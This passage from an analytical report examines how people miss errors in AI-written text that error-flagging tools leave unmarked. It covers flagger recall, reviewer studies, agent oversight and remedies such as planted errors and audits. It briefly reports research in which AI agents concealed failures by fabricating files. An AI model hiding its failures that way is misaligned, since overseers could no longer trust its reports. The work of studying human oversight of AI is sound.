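How easily a person can check the AI's advice also matters. In the court study, the assistant saved the most time on requirements that would otherwise have meant searching many pages for a particular fact. Its citation led straight to the page, where a date or balance often showed whether the requirement was met. The fact-checking raters also had quotations, but a quotation from a website may be unreliable or irrelevant, so they had to evaluate it, and accepting the AI's verdict was easier. The raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions had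 even less evidence to check, because Sonnet gave its reasons without any sources from a search.

The teaching experts also had the advantage of committing to a score before they saw the AI's. This may be why so few of them moved towards a planted error, although the study had no group that saw the AI's score first. In the fact-checking experiments, by contrast, the AI's output appeared above the sentence people had to judge.

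Skill alone does not seem to prevent overreliance. The practised fact-checking raters were better at the task than beginners, but seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. The law students had a lot to gain from being shown where to look because they were new to reviewing debt cases. The same assistant might help experienced court staff less, since they already know where to look, and its mistakes could do them more harm.

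## Where the older findings fail to transfer

In Skitka's cockpit experiment, students who worked without an aid missed only 3 per cent of the events that the aid failed to announce to the other students. People who review AI-written text without flags miss a far larger share of the errors, so the simulator results are a poor guide to how much careful checking flags could displace.

### How much reviewers miss without flags

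Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, summarises a trial in a children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive discharge papers based on either a standard template or a language model's draft. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts in the final analysis. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly. Yesil does not mention a flagging tool.

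In total, the doctors missed 20 of these 44 errors, or 45 per cent. None of the discrepancies left in their records was rated "seriously consequential". The trial took place at a single hospital, and 44 errors of two kinds are a small sample.

Flags can more easily help reviewers who miss this many errors. If a reviewer finds 55 per cent of errors unaided and corrects 90 per cent of flagged errors, a flagger with a recall above 61 per cent cannot do net harm, even if the reviewer ignores everything unflagged. No recall is high enough to guarantee this for people who catch 97 per cent unaided, as Skitka's students did.

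The benefit also depends on which errors the flagger marks. The doctors were already good at catching unsupported additions, so flagging only those would add little, but flagging wrong abbreviations could reveal up to 16 errors that they missed.

Other differences between cockpits and text affect how much trust unflagged text deserves, how much trust people give it, or both.

### Fewer independent sources

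Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has no source at hand as dependable as the gauges in Skitka's experiment. To check the answer, they have to find a source and decide whether that source is reliable.

A reader may miss an error even when checking against a good source. The doctors presumably found unsupported additions easier to catch because nothing in the child's record matched them. A wrongly expanded abbreviation corresponds to an abbreviation in the record, so a quick comparison may seem to confirm it.

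When people have no convenient source to check an answer against, they may judge it by how it looks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A research review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, found that features that made checking easier, such as links to sources, reduced reliance on wrong AI answers more dependably than general warnings did.

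People probably rely on a missing flag more than pilots do because AI output is harder to check, although the text deserves no extra trust. Experiments have found that people rely less on automation when checking is easier, but applying that finding to the unflagged part of a flagged answer is an inference.

### Errors outside the flagger's remit

A fire alarm detects one defined event, whereas a text can contain many kinds of error, such as a wrong date, a missing exception, an overstated finding or a bad conclusion drawn from correct facts. A flagger's published recall applies only to the kinds of error in its test material. *SpanUQ*, for example, estimates the uncertainty of factual claims in English and leaves errors of reasoning to future work.

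Suppose a flagger catches 80 per cent of factual errors and wrongly marks 10 per cent of correct sentences. If 100 of 1,000 sentences are wrong and all the errors are factual, 2.4 per cent of the unmarked sentences are wrong. If a quarter of the errors are of kinds the flagger isn't designed to detect, it catches only 60 of the 100, and the error rate in the unmarked text rises to 4.7 per cent. A reviewer who relied on the published recall of 80 per cent would underestimate that rate by about half.

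Unflagged text therefore deserves less trust than the published recall suggests. This follows from the arithmetic, but the share of errors the flagging tool isn't designed to catch is a made-up figure here, and the real share would vary by type of document.

### Blind spots that the flagger and the writer share

Some flaggers rely on the same model that wrote the text. A common method is to ask the model the same question many times and check whether its answers agree. If it gives a different notice period each time, the answer is probably a guess.

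The researchers behind *SpanUQ* used this method to create training data. For each question, they generated one main answer and 20 further answers. Another model then judged whether each further answer supported or contradicted each claim in the main one. The uncertainty score for a claim is

u = contradictions / (contradictions + supports)

The formula ignores answers that don't mention the claim. It also uses no outside source, so it measures agreement, not truth. If the model wrongly gives the tenant's notice period as one month in all 20 further answers, the claim scores 0 out of 20, the same as a true statement that the model always repeats.

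Generating 20 extra answers each time takes a lot of computation, so the researchers trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the score from the model's internal activity while it writes a single answer.

To test the scores themselves, five independent annotators checked 2,000 claims against outside sources. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives approximate numbers:

| Uncertainty score | Claims | Share that were wrong | Number that were wrong |
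|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% | 91 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% | 44 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% | 31 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% | 59 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% | 148 |

Claims with higher scores are more likely to be wrong, but so many claims have low scores that the lowest band still contains about a quarter of all the errors. Flagging every claim with a score of 0.5 or more would catch about 61 per cent of the errors, and 8.6 per cent of the unflagged claims would be wrong.

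*SpanUQ* describes these missed errors as confident falsehoods that the model repeats in every answer. That can be true of only some of them, because the 8.6 per cent also includes claims that several of the 20 answers contradicted.

One reason to use a probe is that a model's internal activity might reveal uncertainty that its words do not. However, the probe seems to miss even more errors than the scores it learned from. If it flags the most uncertain 20 per cent of claims, 10.5 per cent of the rest are wrong, compared with 18.6 per cent of all claims, which implies that it catches about 55 per cent of the errors. Even if it flags 60 per cent, 6.3 per cent of the rest are wrong.

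*SpanUQ* warns that users may take unhighlighted text as checked. It advises designers to tell users that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and to avoid visual styles that suggest someone has verified the unhighlighted text.

The annotators' results are direct evidence that unflagged claims deserve less trust than their low scores suggest. The researchers did not test the probe on readers, so any claim about how readers respond to such highlights is an inference. If the repeated falsehood is also a common misconception, readers may have no reason to doubt it.

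### Recall that varies with the task

A cockpit alarm does the same job on every flight, but people may use the same text flagger on a summary and a translation in one day. *SHAM-Bench* combines 6,461 AI-written texts from six kinds of task, in which people had marked the unsupported passages.

OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, prompted to look for unsupported passages and allowed to reason first, marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages labelled as unsupported (74.9 per cent). GPT-5.4 sorted the 2,524 complete misses by cause and attributed 64 per cent of them to labelling errors, such as marks on statements that the source did support. Excluding those errors would raise recall to about 89 per cent, but this is probably too high because the researchers did not remove labelling errors from the passages that GPT-5-mini found. A single overlapping word counted as a find, so a reviewer might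 see only part of an unsupported passage highlighted.

Most of the genuine misses were subtle, such as a general rule drawn from a single example. A human reader could easily miss these too.

The overall figure hides large differences between tasks. The table compares the recall scores of GPT-5-mini with those of a detector trained on a collection called RAGTruth:

| Test material | GPT-5-mini | Detector trained on RAGTruth |
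|---|---|---|
| Answers based on a given text (RAGTruth) | 62% | 87% |
| Summaries (RAGTruth) | 56% | 84% |
| Summaries (FaithBench) | 36% | 32% |
| Summaries by older systems (Zhou) | 61% | 42% |
| Answers to open questions (FAVABench) | 42% | 46% |
| Answers to open questions (Mu-SHROOM) | 94% | 76% |

These scores measure the share of unsupported words that a detector marked, averaged over texts. They are not pure recall, because a detector apparently scores zero on an error-free text if it flags anything. The source collections also had different rules for what to mark. Still, the trained detector's score fell from 84 to 32 per cent between two sets of summaries, and checking either set would look like the same job to a reviewer.

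The right amount of trust in unflagged text can therefore go up or down when the task changes. This benchmark measured how detectors' recall varies but did not test readers. The closest evidence on people comes from the 2004 mammography experiment, in which some readers did not notice that the software was missing many more cancers than before.

### Models that change every few months

The aids in the simulator experiments had fixed reliability, so people could learn what to expect. But a company may replace the model behind its chatbot or its flagger without changing how the highlights look.

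*SpanUQ* needs a separate probe for each model it monitors, and a score of 0.9 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. Changing the settings of a single model can also affect its results. In *SHAM-Bench*, letting the small model Qwen3-4B reason before answering raised its F1, which combines recall with the share of marks that are right, from 0.30 to 0.44.

A better writing model can make unflagged text more accurate while making the flagger look worse. Suppose a new model reduces the share of wrong sentences from 10 to 2 per cent, but the remaining errors are subtle and the flagger's recall falls from 80 to 40 per cent. If the false alarm rate stays at 10 per cent, the error rate in unflagged text falls from 2.4 to 1.3 per cent, but the share of flags that are right also falls, from 47 to about 8 per cent. A reviewer who judged the tool by its flags would trust the unflagged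 text less, even though it had become more accurate.

Newer models are not better in every respect. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which training models to reason better made them more likely to invent software tools or use real ones wrongly. The trust reviewers developed with an older model may therefore be too high or too low for a newer one. This is an inference, since none of these studies followed the same reviewers through a change of model.

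### Long series of actions

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running code and sending messages. Its user may have to approve some of these steps while thinking about the task itself.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably oversee AI agents as developers now design them. An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Repeated requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. As people do less of the work themselves, they also lose the skill to judge it. Mitchell and colleagues call this the "irony of automation", a term Lisanne Bainbridge introduced in 1983.

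The paper rejects the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. That difference is real, but the prediction that people won't adapt is less certain, because much of the evidence consists of self-reports or comes from other tasks, such as essay writing.

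Even rare errors add up over a long series of actions. If each of 100 unflagged actions has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 39 per cent. An agent may also build on an early mistake in later steps, or do something the user cannot undo.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an agent's work. Each of the 36 participants was given six short Python tasks and a coding agent that wrote the solutions. In a third of the tasks the code was correct, in a third it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, and in a third it had a silent defect, which the check did not detect.

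In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal the error, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The instructions said that the automatic check covered only basic functions. Participants could inspect and run the code themselves, and they moved on when the check had passed and they were satisfied. The researchers recorded how far the checking went in 71 silent-defect cases:

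| How the checking ended | Cases |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required check | 6 |
| The participant made only general checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| The participant tested a relevant risk, but not in a way that could reveal the defect | 5 |
| A test revealed the defect, but the participant did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
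| The participant fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants left 43 of the 71 defects (61 per cent) in place, most often because they ran a general check that could not expose the defect. When a test did reveal a defect, they usually recognised it.

In the cockpit experiments, Skitka's students only had to look at the right gauge, but these participants had to work out what might be wrong and devise a test for it. Skill seems to have helped, since beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, participants still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

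A passed check is similar to a missing flag, because both suggest that nothing is wrong. But every group in the study had the automatic check, so the results can't show how much it reduced other checking. The catch rate also ranged from 8 to 75 per cent across tasks, so the overall figure depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

Each task involved one short function, so we can only infer how people would do with a long series of actions. They would probably do worse, because they would have more to check and less idea of where to look. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files. A clean report from such an agent would deserve still less trust.

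### Few chances to learn about missed errors

Text reviewers seldom get feedback on missed errors, which the students in Dixon's study got after every trial. Without it, reviewers probably overestimate the share of errors a flagger catches and so trust unflagged text too much.

Dissanayake and colleagues provide some evidence on what feedback can do. Participants did three tasks, saw how their solutions had performed, and then did three more. These are the shares of silent-defect cases that reached each stage:

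| Stage of checking | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Made any extra check | 92% | 91% |
| Tested a risk relevant to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect | 28% | 51% |

People did not check more often after feedback, but their checks worked better. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because no group repeated the tasks without feedback. Average confidence on silent-defect tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. Feedback may therefore improve checking without making people better at judging whether they have checked enough.

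A visible failure may also have only a brief effect. When a silent defect came directly after a task with a failed check, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. One apparent success may be enough for people to relax again, but this result is tentative because only six people had the second order and the tasks differed in difficulty.

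A reviewer's corrections also don't show what the reviewer missed. The emergency doctors edited 83 per cent of the AI drafts but left most of the wrong abbreviations in place.

### Are text reviewers more careful than pilots?

Text reviewers may be more sceptical than pilots because they have heard that chatbots make mistakes. They also usually have more time. If these differences lead them to read everything closely, they will neglect unflagged text less than the older experiments suggest.

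Some evidence supports this view. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect cases, participants did more than the required check. In Kim and colleagues' medical question experiment, warnings on some answers did not make people worse at catching errors in the answers without warnings.

Doctors also seem to spend substantial time on AI drafts. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a pilot trial that 17 doctors completed at Kyoto University Hospital. Those who edited AI drafts finished discharge summaries about a minute faster than those who wrote their own, a difference that could be due to chance. The doctors given drafts evidently did not just sign them, but they may have spent the time rewriting sentences rather than looking for errors.

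Time alone did not ensure good results in the programming study. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they did not. More careful checking may explain some of that gap, but fixing a defect also takes time. In interviews before the experiment, people told Dissanayake and colleagues that they checked less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake or when the AI had done well so far.

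People who are sceptical of AI in general may still not check a particular statement. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which a warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention made people more sceptical of AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false claims.

Few studies in the review measured scepticism or checking separately from reliance, so it gives little evidence on whether text reviewers are more sceptical than pilots. The programming study suggests that many text reviewers do make an effort to check, but it gives less reason to expect that they will find unflagged errors.

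### What carries over from the older research

The attention explanation is plausible for text as well as cockpits. One interviewee scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background, much as pilots with a reliable aid spent less time looking at their gauges. However, the programming study shows that looking at the work may not be enough.

False alarms also remain a problem. In *SHAM-Bench*, an average of 26 to 61 per cent of the words GPT-5-mini marked matched human labels, depending on the test set. Some mismatches reflect bad labels, but reviewers would probably still see many false flags. In the experiments with speech transcripts and translations, some people ignored marks that were often wrong. The finding that false flags make people comply less with flags therefore carries over, but it is less certain that they make people check more of the unflagged text.

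People also draw conclusions from the absence of a warning, whether they are monitoring alarms or reading text. When only some headlines were marked, readers were more willing to share the unmarked ones, and one programmer said of the tests and the automatic check that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Bayes' rule applies to both alarms and text. But Skitka chose which events her aid would miss, so she knew that it announced 94 per cent of events. To judge unflagged text in the same way, a reviewer would need an equally good estimate of recall for the current model, on the same kind of document and for every kind of error that matters.

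## Keeping reviewers alert to unflagged text

Few reviewers will have an estimate of recall that good, so whoever runs the review process needs other ways to keep them checking unflagged sentences. The easiest is to tell them about the problem.

### Training, reminders and accountability

Skitka's follow-up experiment, in which students flew alone or in pairs, compared three kinds of training. Some students learned that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and the map, and others learned that they had to. The rest also learned about automation bias, including the difference between omission and commission errors and how to avoid each.

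Students taught about automation bias followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.84 for students told that they could check and 3.31 for students told that they must. But the training did not significantly change how many unannounced events students missed.

A likely reason is that seeing a directive reminds students of their training and that the directive might be wrong. Nothing appears when the aid misses an event, so students have to keep watching the gauges the whole time. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" with every directive. That reminder could not help with events the aid missed, and it did not reduce commission errors either.

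The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, though. With 32 crews (single students or pairs) for each kind of training, and given how much their scores varied, it had only about a one in four chance of detecting a one-third drop in missed events. But the 2010 review, which drew on more research, did not reach a more favorable conclusion about training. The closest evidence on language models is the warning that failed to change how medical students used ChatGPT's diagnostic advice, but that warning was about wrong advice, not missing flags.

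Another experiment in Skitka's report suggests why instructions have so little effect. Seventy students read about a pilot whose computer reports a fire in one engine while the gauges show that the other is failing, and were told how reliable each source was. Given this information, they generally followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concludes that people in the simulator made commission errors because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they looked and discounted them.

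If the same is true of text, showing the lease clause beside each sentence should work better than telling reviewers to open the lease. Fact-checkers benefited, at least at first, from seeing evidence without a verdict. But to help reviewers catch unflagged errors, the tool would have to find the relevant clause for every sentence, including those it doesn't flag.

Making people answer for their work has had mixed results. Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but this came from a later analysis of the same data. Conscientious pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

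*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a more encouraging experiment, in which 52 students identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60 per cent of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80 per cent of the time, but the experimenters found no such difference among students they held accountable. The result covers identification errors of all kinds, so it does not show whether accountability helps people notice what an aid has missed. Neither experiment involved language models.

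### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers who have to form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer cannot simply adopt that answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this idea on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals.

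Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it. Buçinca and colleagues call these last three designs "cognitive forcing", because they are meant to make people think before they accept the advice. The three did not differ significantly from one another. These are the shares of meals for which people chose the right ingredient to remove:

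| Meals | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing roughly halved the harm from wrong AI suggestions, but people still did much worse on the meals with those suggestions than people who had no AI. People who used the forcing designs also rated them as more complex. When the AI was wrong on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, forcing significantly helped only people who enjoy demanding mental work.

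The AI's mistakes were partly like missing flags, because it left the ingredient highest in carbohydrates off its list of the foods on the plate. But it also suggested replacing a different ingredient, so a person could go wrong by overlooking the omission or by following the suggestion. A plain highlight makes no suggestion, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for flagged text.

Judging first did not help in a more recent trial with doctors. The commentary *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes the trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers reduced its accuracy from 90 per cent to 60, 50 and finally zero. The physicians' own accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 per cent. Only six volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 18 said so when asked directly.

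In the final block, physicians who formed their own view first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Some of that gap may be chance, because the trial had so few physicians. The researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, so a physician's first impression may have been a poor guide too. Neely notes that 38 per cent of the participants were still in training and that the AI failed more abruptly than most systems do in practice. Even so, the trial is a reason not to assume that judging first protects people when a tool stops working.

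The equivalent for a flagger is to hide the highlights until the reviewer has read the answer and marked any doubtful sentences. Kunar's 2022 experiment with mammograms supports this order, although people in the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues searched less of the image when they knew marks would follow. A tool could discourage skimming by requiring a verdict on each sentence before it shows the flags, but that would take longer. Delayed highlights on language model answers appear to be untested.

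### Planted errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare, partly because they stop searching sooner. Planting known errors makes errors more common, and reviewers can find out immediately whether they caught the planted ones.

Airports already do this with X-ray images of baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. Screeners then learn whether they spotted it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who miss too many of these pictures to take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88 per cent of the pictures.

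The planted images are not always convincing. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of them, and after a correction for how the researchers had chosen the sample, 34 per cent looked wrong in some way. Some objects seemed to pass through other items, and some lay where no terrorist would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. If screeners learn to spot bad fakes, their scores will overstate how well they find real weapons. Errors planted in text carry the same risk if their style doesn't match the rest of the answer.

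The US Transportation Security Administration also projects fictional threats, according to GAO, the US Congress's audit office. GAO withheld the operators' scores because the data were sensitive, classified or of doubtful reliability, so outsiders cannot judge how well the American programme works.

In a laboratory study, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. Students found more of the rare Ts, with no increase in false alarms, when the researchers mixed in extra trials that always contained a T and gave feedback on those trials.

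In a later experiment, students searched for either a T or an O. When all the planted targets were of one kind, students became better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye movements in a further experiment showed that this happened because students looked first at shapes that resembled the target the researchers planted most often. The planting therefore changed where they looked more than how much they looked at.

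A reviewer who keeps finding planted mistakes in dates may therefore get better at checking dates but not at noticing a missing exception, so the planted errors need to include the kinds that the flagger misses. But letters on a screen are much simpler than sentences, and Becker and colleagues leave open whether the benefit might spread within a broader category in real work.

They also describe earlier experiments in which an eye tracker showed people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. This did not make people search more thoroughly. A review tool that points out unread sentences may also fail to make reviewers more thorough.

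*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes "reliance drills", in which an organisation secretly plants mistakes in an AI's output and sees whether the user notices. The drills resemble the fake scam emails that companies send to test their staff. The people running the drill can edit the output by hand or instruct the model to mislead. When instructed to mislead, GPT-4o Mini gave a confident wrong answer to a question about heart sounds that it usually got right.

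Hunter and colleagues recommend that investigators assess the risks before a drill, make sure afterwards that nobody has acted on the false advice, and explain the exercise to the people they tested. Where a mistake could be catastrophic, as in the control of nuclear weapons, drills should happen only in a separate training environment. Drills could also make staff anxious, teach them to distrust good advice, or drive them to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

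A drill for people reviewing flagged text would plant a mistake in an unflagged sentence. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would solve better alone, so measuring it also requires results from people working without the AI.

Researchers have planted errors in AI text to measure how well people catch them, as in the Accenture and translation experiments. It seems that nobody has tested whether regularly planting errors in language model output keeps reviewers alert to unflagged text.

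### Marks for text that nobody has checked

The remedies so far try to change how reviewers behave. A designer can also change what a missing flag means by using separate marks for suspect sentences, sentences the tool checked without finding a problem, and sentences it did not check.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 sentences are wrong, and that the tool can compare only 700 of the sentences with a source. Errors are equally common in both parts, so 70 of them are in the 700 sentences that the tool can check. With 80 per cent recall and a 10 per cent false alarm rate, it flags 56 of those errors and 63 correct sentences:

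| What the reviewer sees | Sentences | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suspect" | 119 | 56 | 47% |
| "Checked, no problem found" | 581 | 14 | 2.4% |
| "Not checked" | 300 | 30 | 10% |

If the tool marked only the suspect sentences, the other 881 would look alike, and 5 per cent of them would be wrong. A separate mark on the 300 sentences that contain most of those errors shows the reviewer where to look.

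Reviewers may take "checked" to mean "correct". Students who saw highlights on supporting facts accepted more wrong answers, and a "checked" mark might have a similar effect on the 14 errors it covers. With more specific wording, such as "dates and amounts match the lease", the reviewer would at least know what the tool had compared. But "TRUE" stamps on some headlines made people less willing to share the unstamped ones, so a positive mark can also make readers warier of unmarked text.

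Experiments with AI answers have tested marks for likely correct text, but apparently none has tested an explicit "not checked" mark and counted unflagged errors separately. It is therefore unknown how reviewers would respond to these two marks combined with error flags.

### Random audits and the flagging threshold

In an audit, a second person carefully checks a random sample of the sentences the flagger left unmarked. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a similar proposal, in which experts would spot-check medical AI products or audit random samples once the products are in use.

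The auditor should check the AI's original wording without seeing the first reviewer's changes. Comparing the auditor's findings with those changes afterwards shows how many unflagged errors the text contained and what share the reviewer caught. Unlike planted errors, these are mistakes the model makes and the flagger misses in actual use.

Small audits of unmarked text give only rough estimates because errors there are rare. Suppose that for every 1,000 sentences in a large collection, the flagger correctly marks 80 errors and leaves 830 sentences unmarked. An auditor who checks 300 unmarked sentences and finds seven errors would estimate the error rate at 2.3 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8 per cent. The flagger's recall could therefore be anywhere from about 67 to 91 per cent. Even finding no errors in 300 sentences would show only that the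 rate is probably below 1 per cent.

Audits could also give reviewers the feedback they usually lack. Feedback may have helped the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but no one seems to have tested whether audits of unflagged sentences would help people who review language model output.

Another option is to lower the flagger's threshold so that it marks more sentences and misses fewer errors. Suppose this raises recall from 80 to 95 per cent and the false alarm rate from 10 to 30 per cent. In 1,000 sentences with 100 errors, the number of flags rises from 170 to 365 and the number of unflagged errors falls from 20 to 5. The reviewer has to check 13 extra flags for each additional error flagged.

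A more sensitive setting may not increase the number of errors that reviewers correct. If they fix 90 per cent of flagged errors and 40 per cent of unflagged ones at the original setting, they fix 80 of the 100 errors. At the more sensitive setting, they must fix at least 82 per cent of flagged errors to do as well. Some people correcting speech transcripts began to ignore marks that appeared often, but student pilots did better with a more sensitive traffic alert.

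Developers often measure recall at several thresholds without involving reviewers, but these measurements cannot show when people start to ignore flags. The best threshold for reviewing language model output is still unknown and probably differs between tasks.

### How to test a flagger with people

An organisation can run an experiment to test whether a flagger, or one of these remedies, works for its own reviewers. It plants errors in a set of answers, some in flagged text and some in unflagged text, so that it knows where they are. It then randomly assigns reviewers to see the answers with or without flags, and gives everyone the same sources and time.

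Experimenters can decide which errors go unflagged in two ways. They can run the real flagger on the finished text and keep its marks unchanged, so that the unflagged errors are the kinds the tool actually misses. Or they can choose at random which errors to flag, and vary the choice between reviewers. This separates the effect of a flag from the difficulty of the error, but the unflagged errors may be easier to spot than those a real tool misses. An organisation deciding whether to buy a tool should use the tool's real marks.

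Reviewers who are shown flags should first practise on enough material to form an opinion of the tool. If they first use it in the test, they may be more careful than they would be after a month of using it.

The most important result is the share of unflagged errors that reviewers caught, which the experimenters should report separately for each group. They should also report the share of flagged errors that reviewers corrected, the number of correct sentences that reviewers made worse, the time reviewers took and the sentences they checked against a source. Together, these results show whether the flags do net harm.

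Testing a remedy, such as "not checked" marks, requires an additional group of reviewers who see both the flags and the marks. Comparing this group only with reviewers who see no flags would mix the effect of the marks with the effect of the flags.

### How many judgements a test needs

Each time a reviewer catches or misses an unflagged error counts as one judgement. To compare two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is approximately

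n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80 per cent, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 50 to 35 per cent, the formula gives 167 judgements per group. A fall from 50 to 45 per cent would need more than 1,500.

With the flagger that misses 20 errors in every 1,000 sentences, reviewers in each group would have to read about 8,350 sentences to encounter 167 unflagged errors. Experimenters plant errors to avoid this much reading and to avoid having to find all the errors beforehand.

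Judgements by the same reviewer are not independent, because a careful person catches more errors than a careless one throughout the test. If each reviewer meets m unflagged errors, the experimenters should multiply n by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how similar one reviewer's judgements are to each other. The table assumes a value of 0.1, which a small pilot test could replace with a better estimate:

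| Unflagged errors per reviewer | Judgements per group | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 234 | 47 |
| 10 | 318 | 32 |
| 20 | 485 | 25 |

Doubling the errors per reviewer from 10 to 20 reduces the number of reviewers needed in each group by only seven. However many errors each person sees, a test with this correlation needs at least 17 reviewers per group.

The errors also vary in difficulty, as the silent defects in the programming study did. If every reviewer sees the same ten errors, the result may depend on those ten, so it is better to prepare many errors and give different reviewers different sets.

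Planting more unflagged errors reduces how much each reviewer has to read, but it also changes the test conditions. At the natural rate, a reviewer has to read 500 sentences to encounter ten unflagged errors. Doubling that rate with planted errors cuts the reading to 250 sentences, but if the rate of flagged errors stays the same, the flagger's recall falls from 80 to 67 per cent. Reviewers who notice the drop may check more carefully, as Dixon's students did with an aid that missed a lot.

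The experimenters can keep recall at 80 per cent by doubling the flagged errors too. But a fifth of all sentences would then be wrong, and about 67 per cent of flags would be right instead of 47 per cent unless the experimenters also added false flags. Finding more errors gives reviewers more reason to search every sentence. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, the planted trials raised the share of displays with a target from 10 to 25 per cent, and students found more of the real targets as a result. A test with many planted errors may therefore overstate how often reviewers catch unflagged errors in ordinary work and hide some of the neglect it is meant to measure.

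Researchers can check for this distortion by giving some reviewers in each group a longer text with errors at close to the natural rate. If these reviewers catch a smaller share of the unflagged errors than the others do, their results are the better guide to everyday reviewing.
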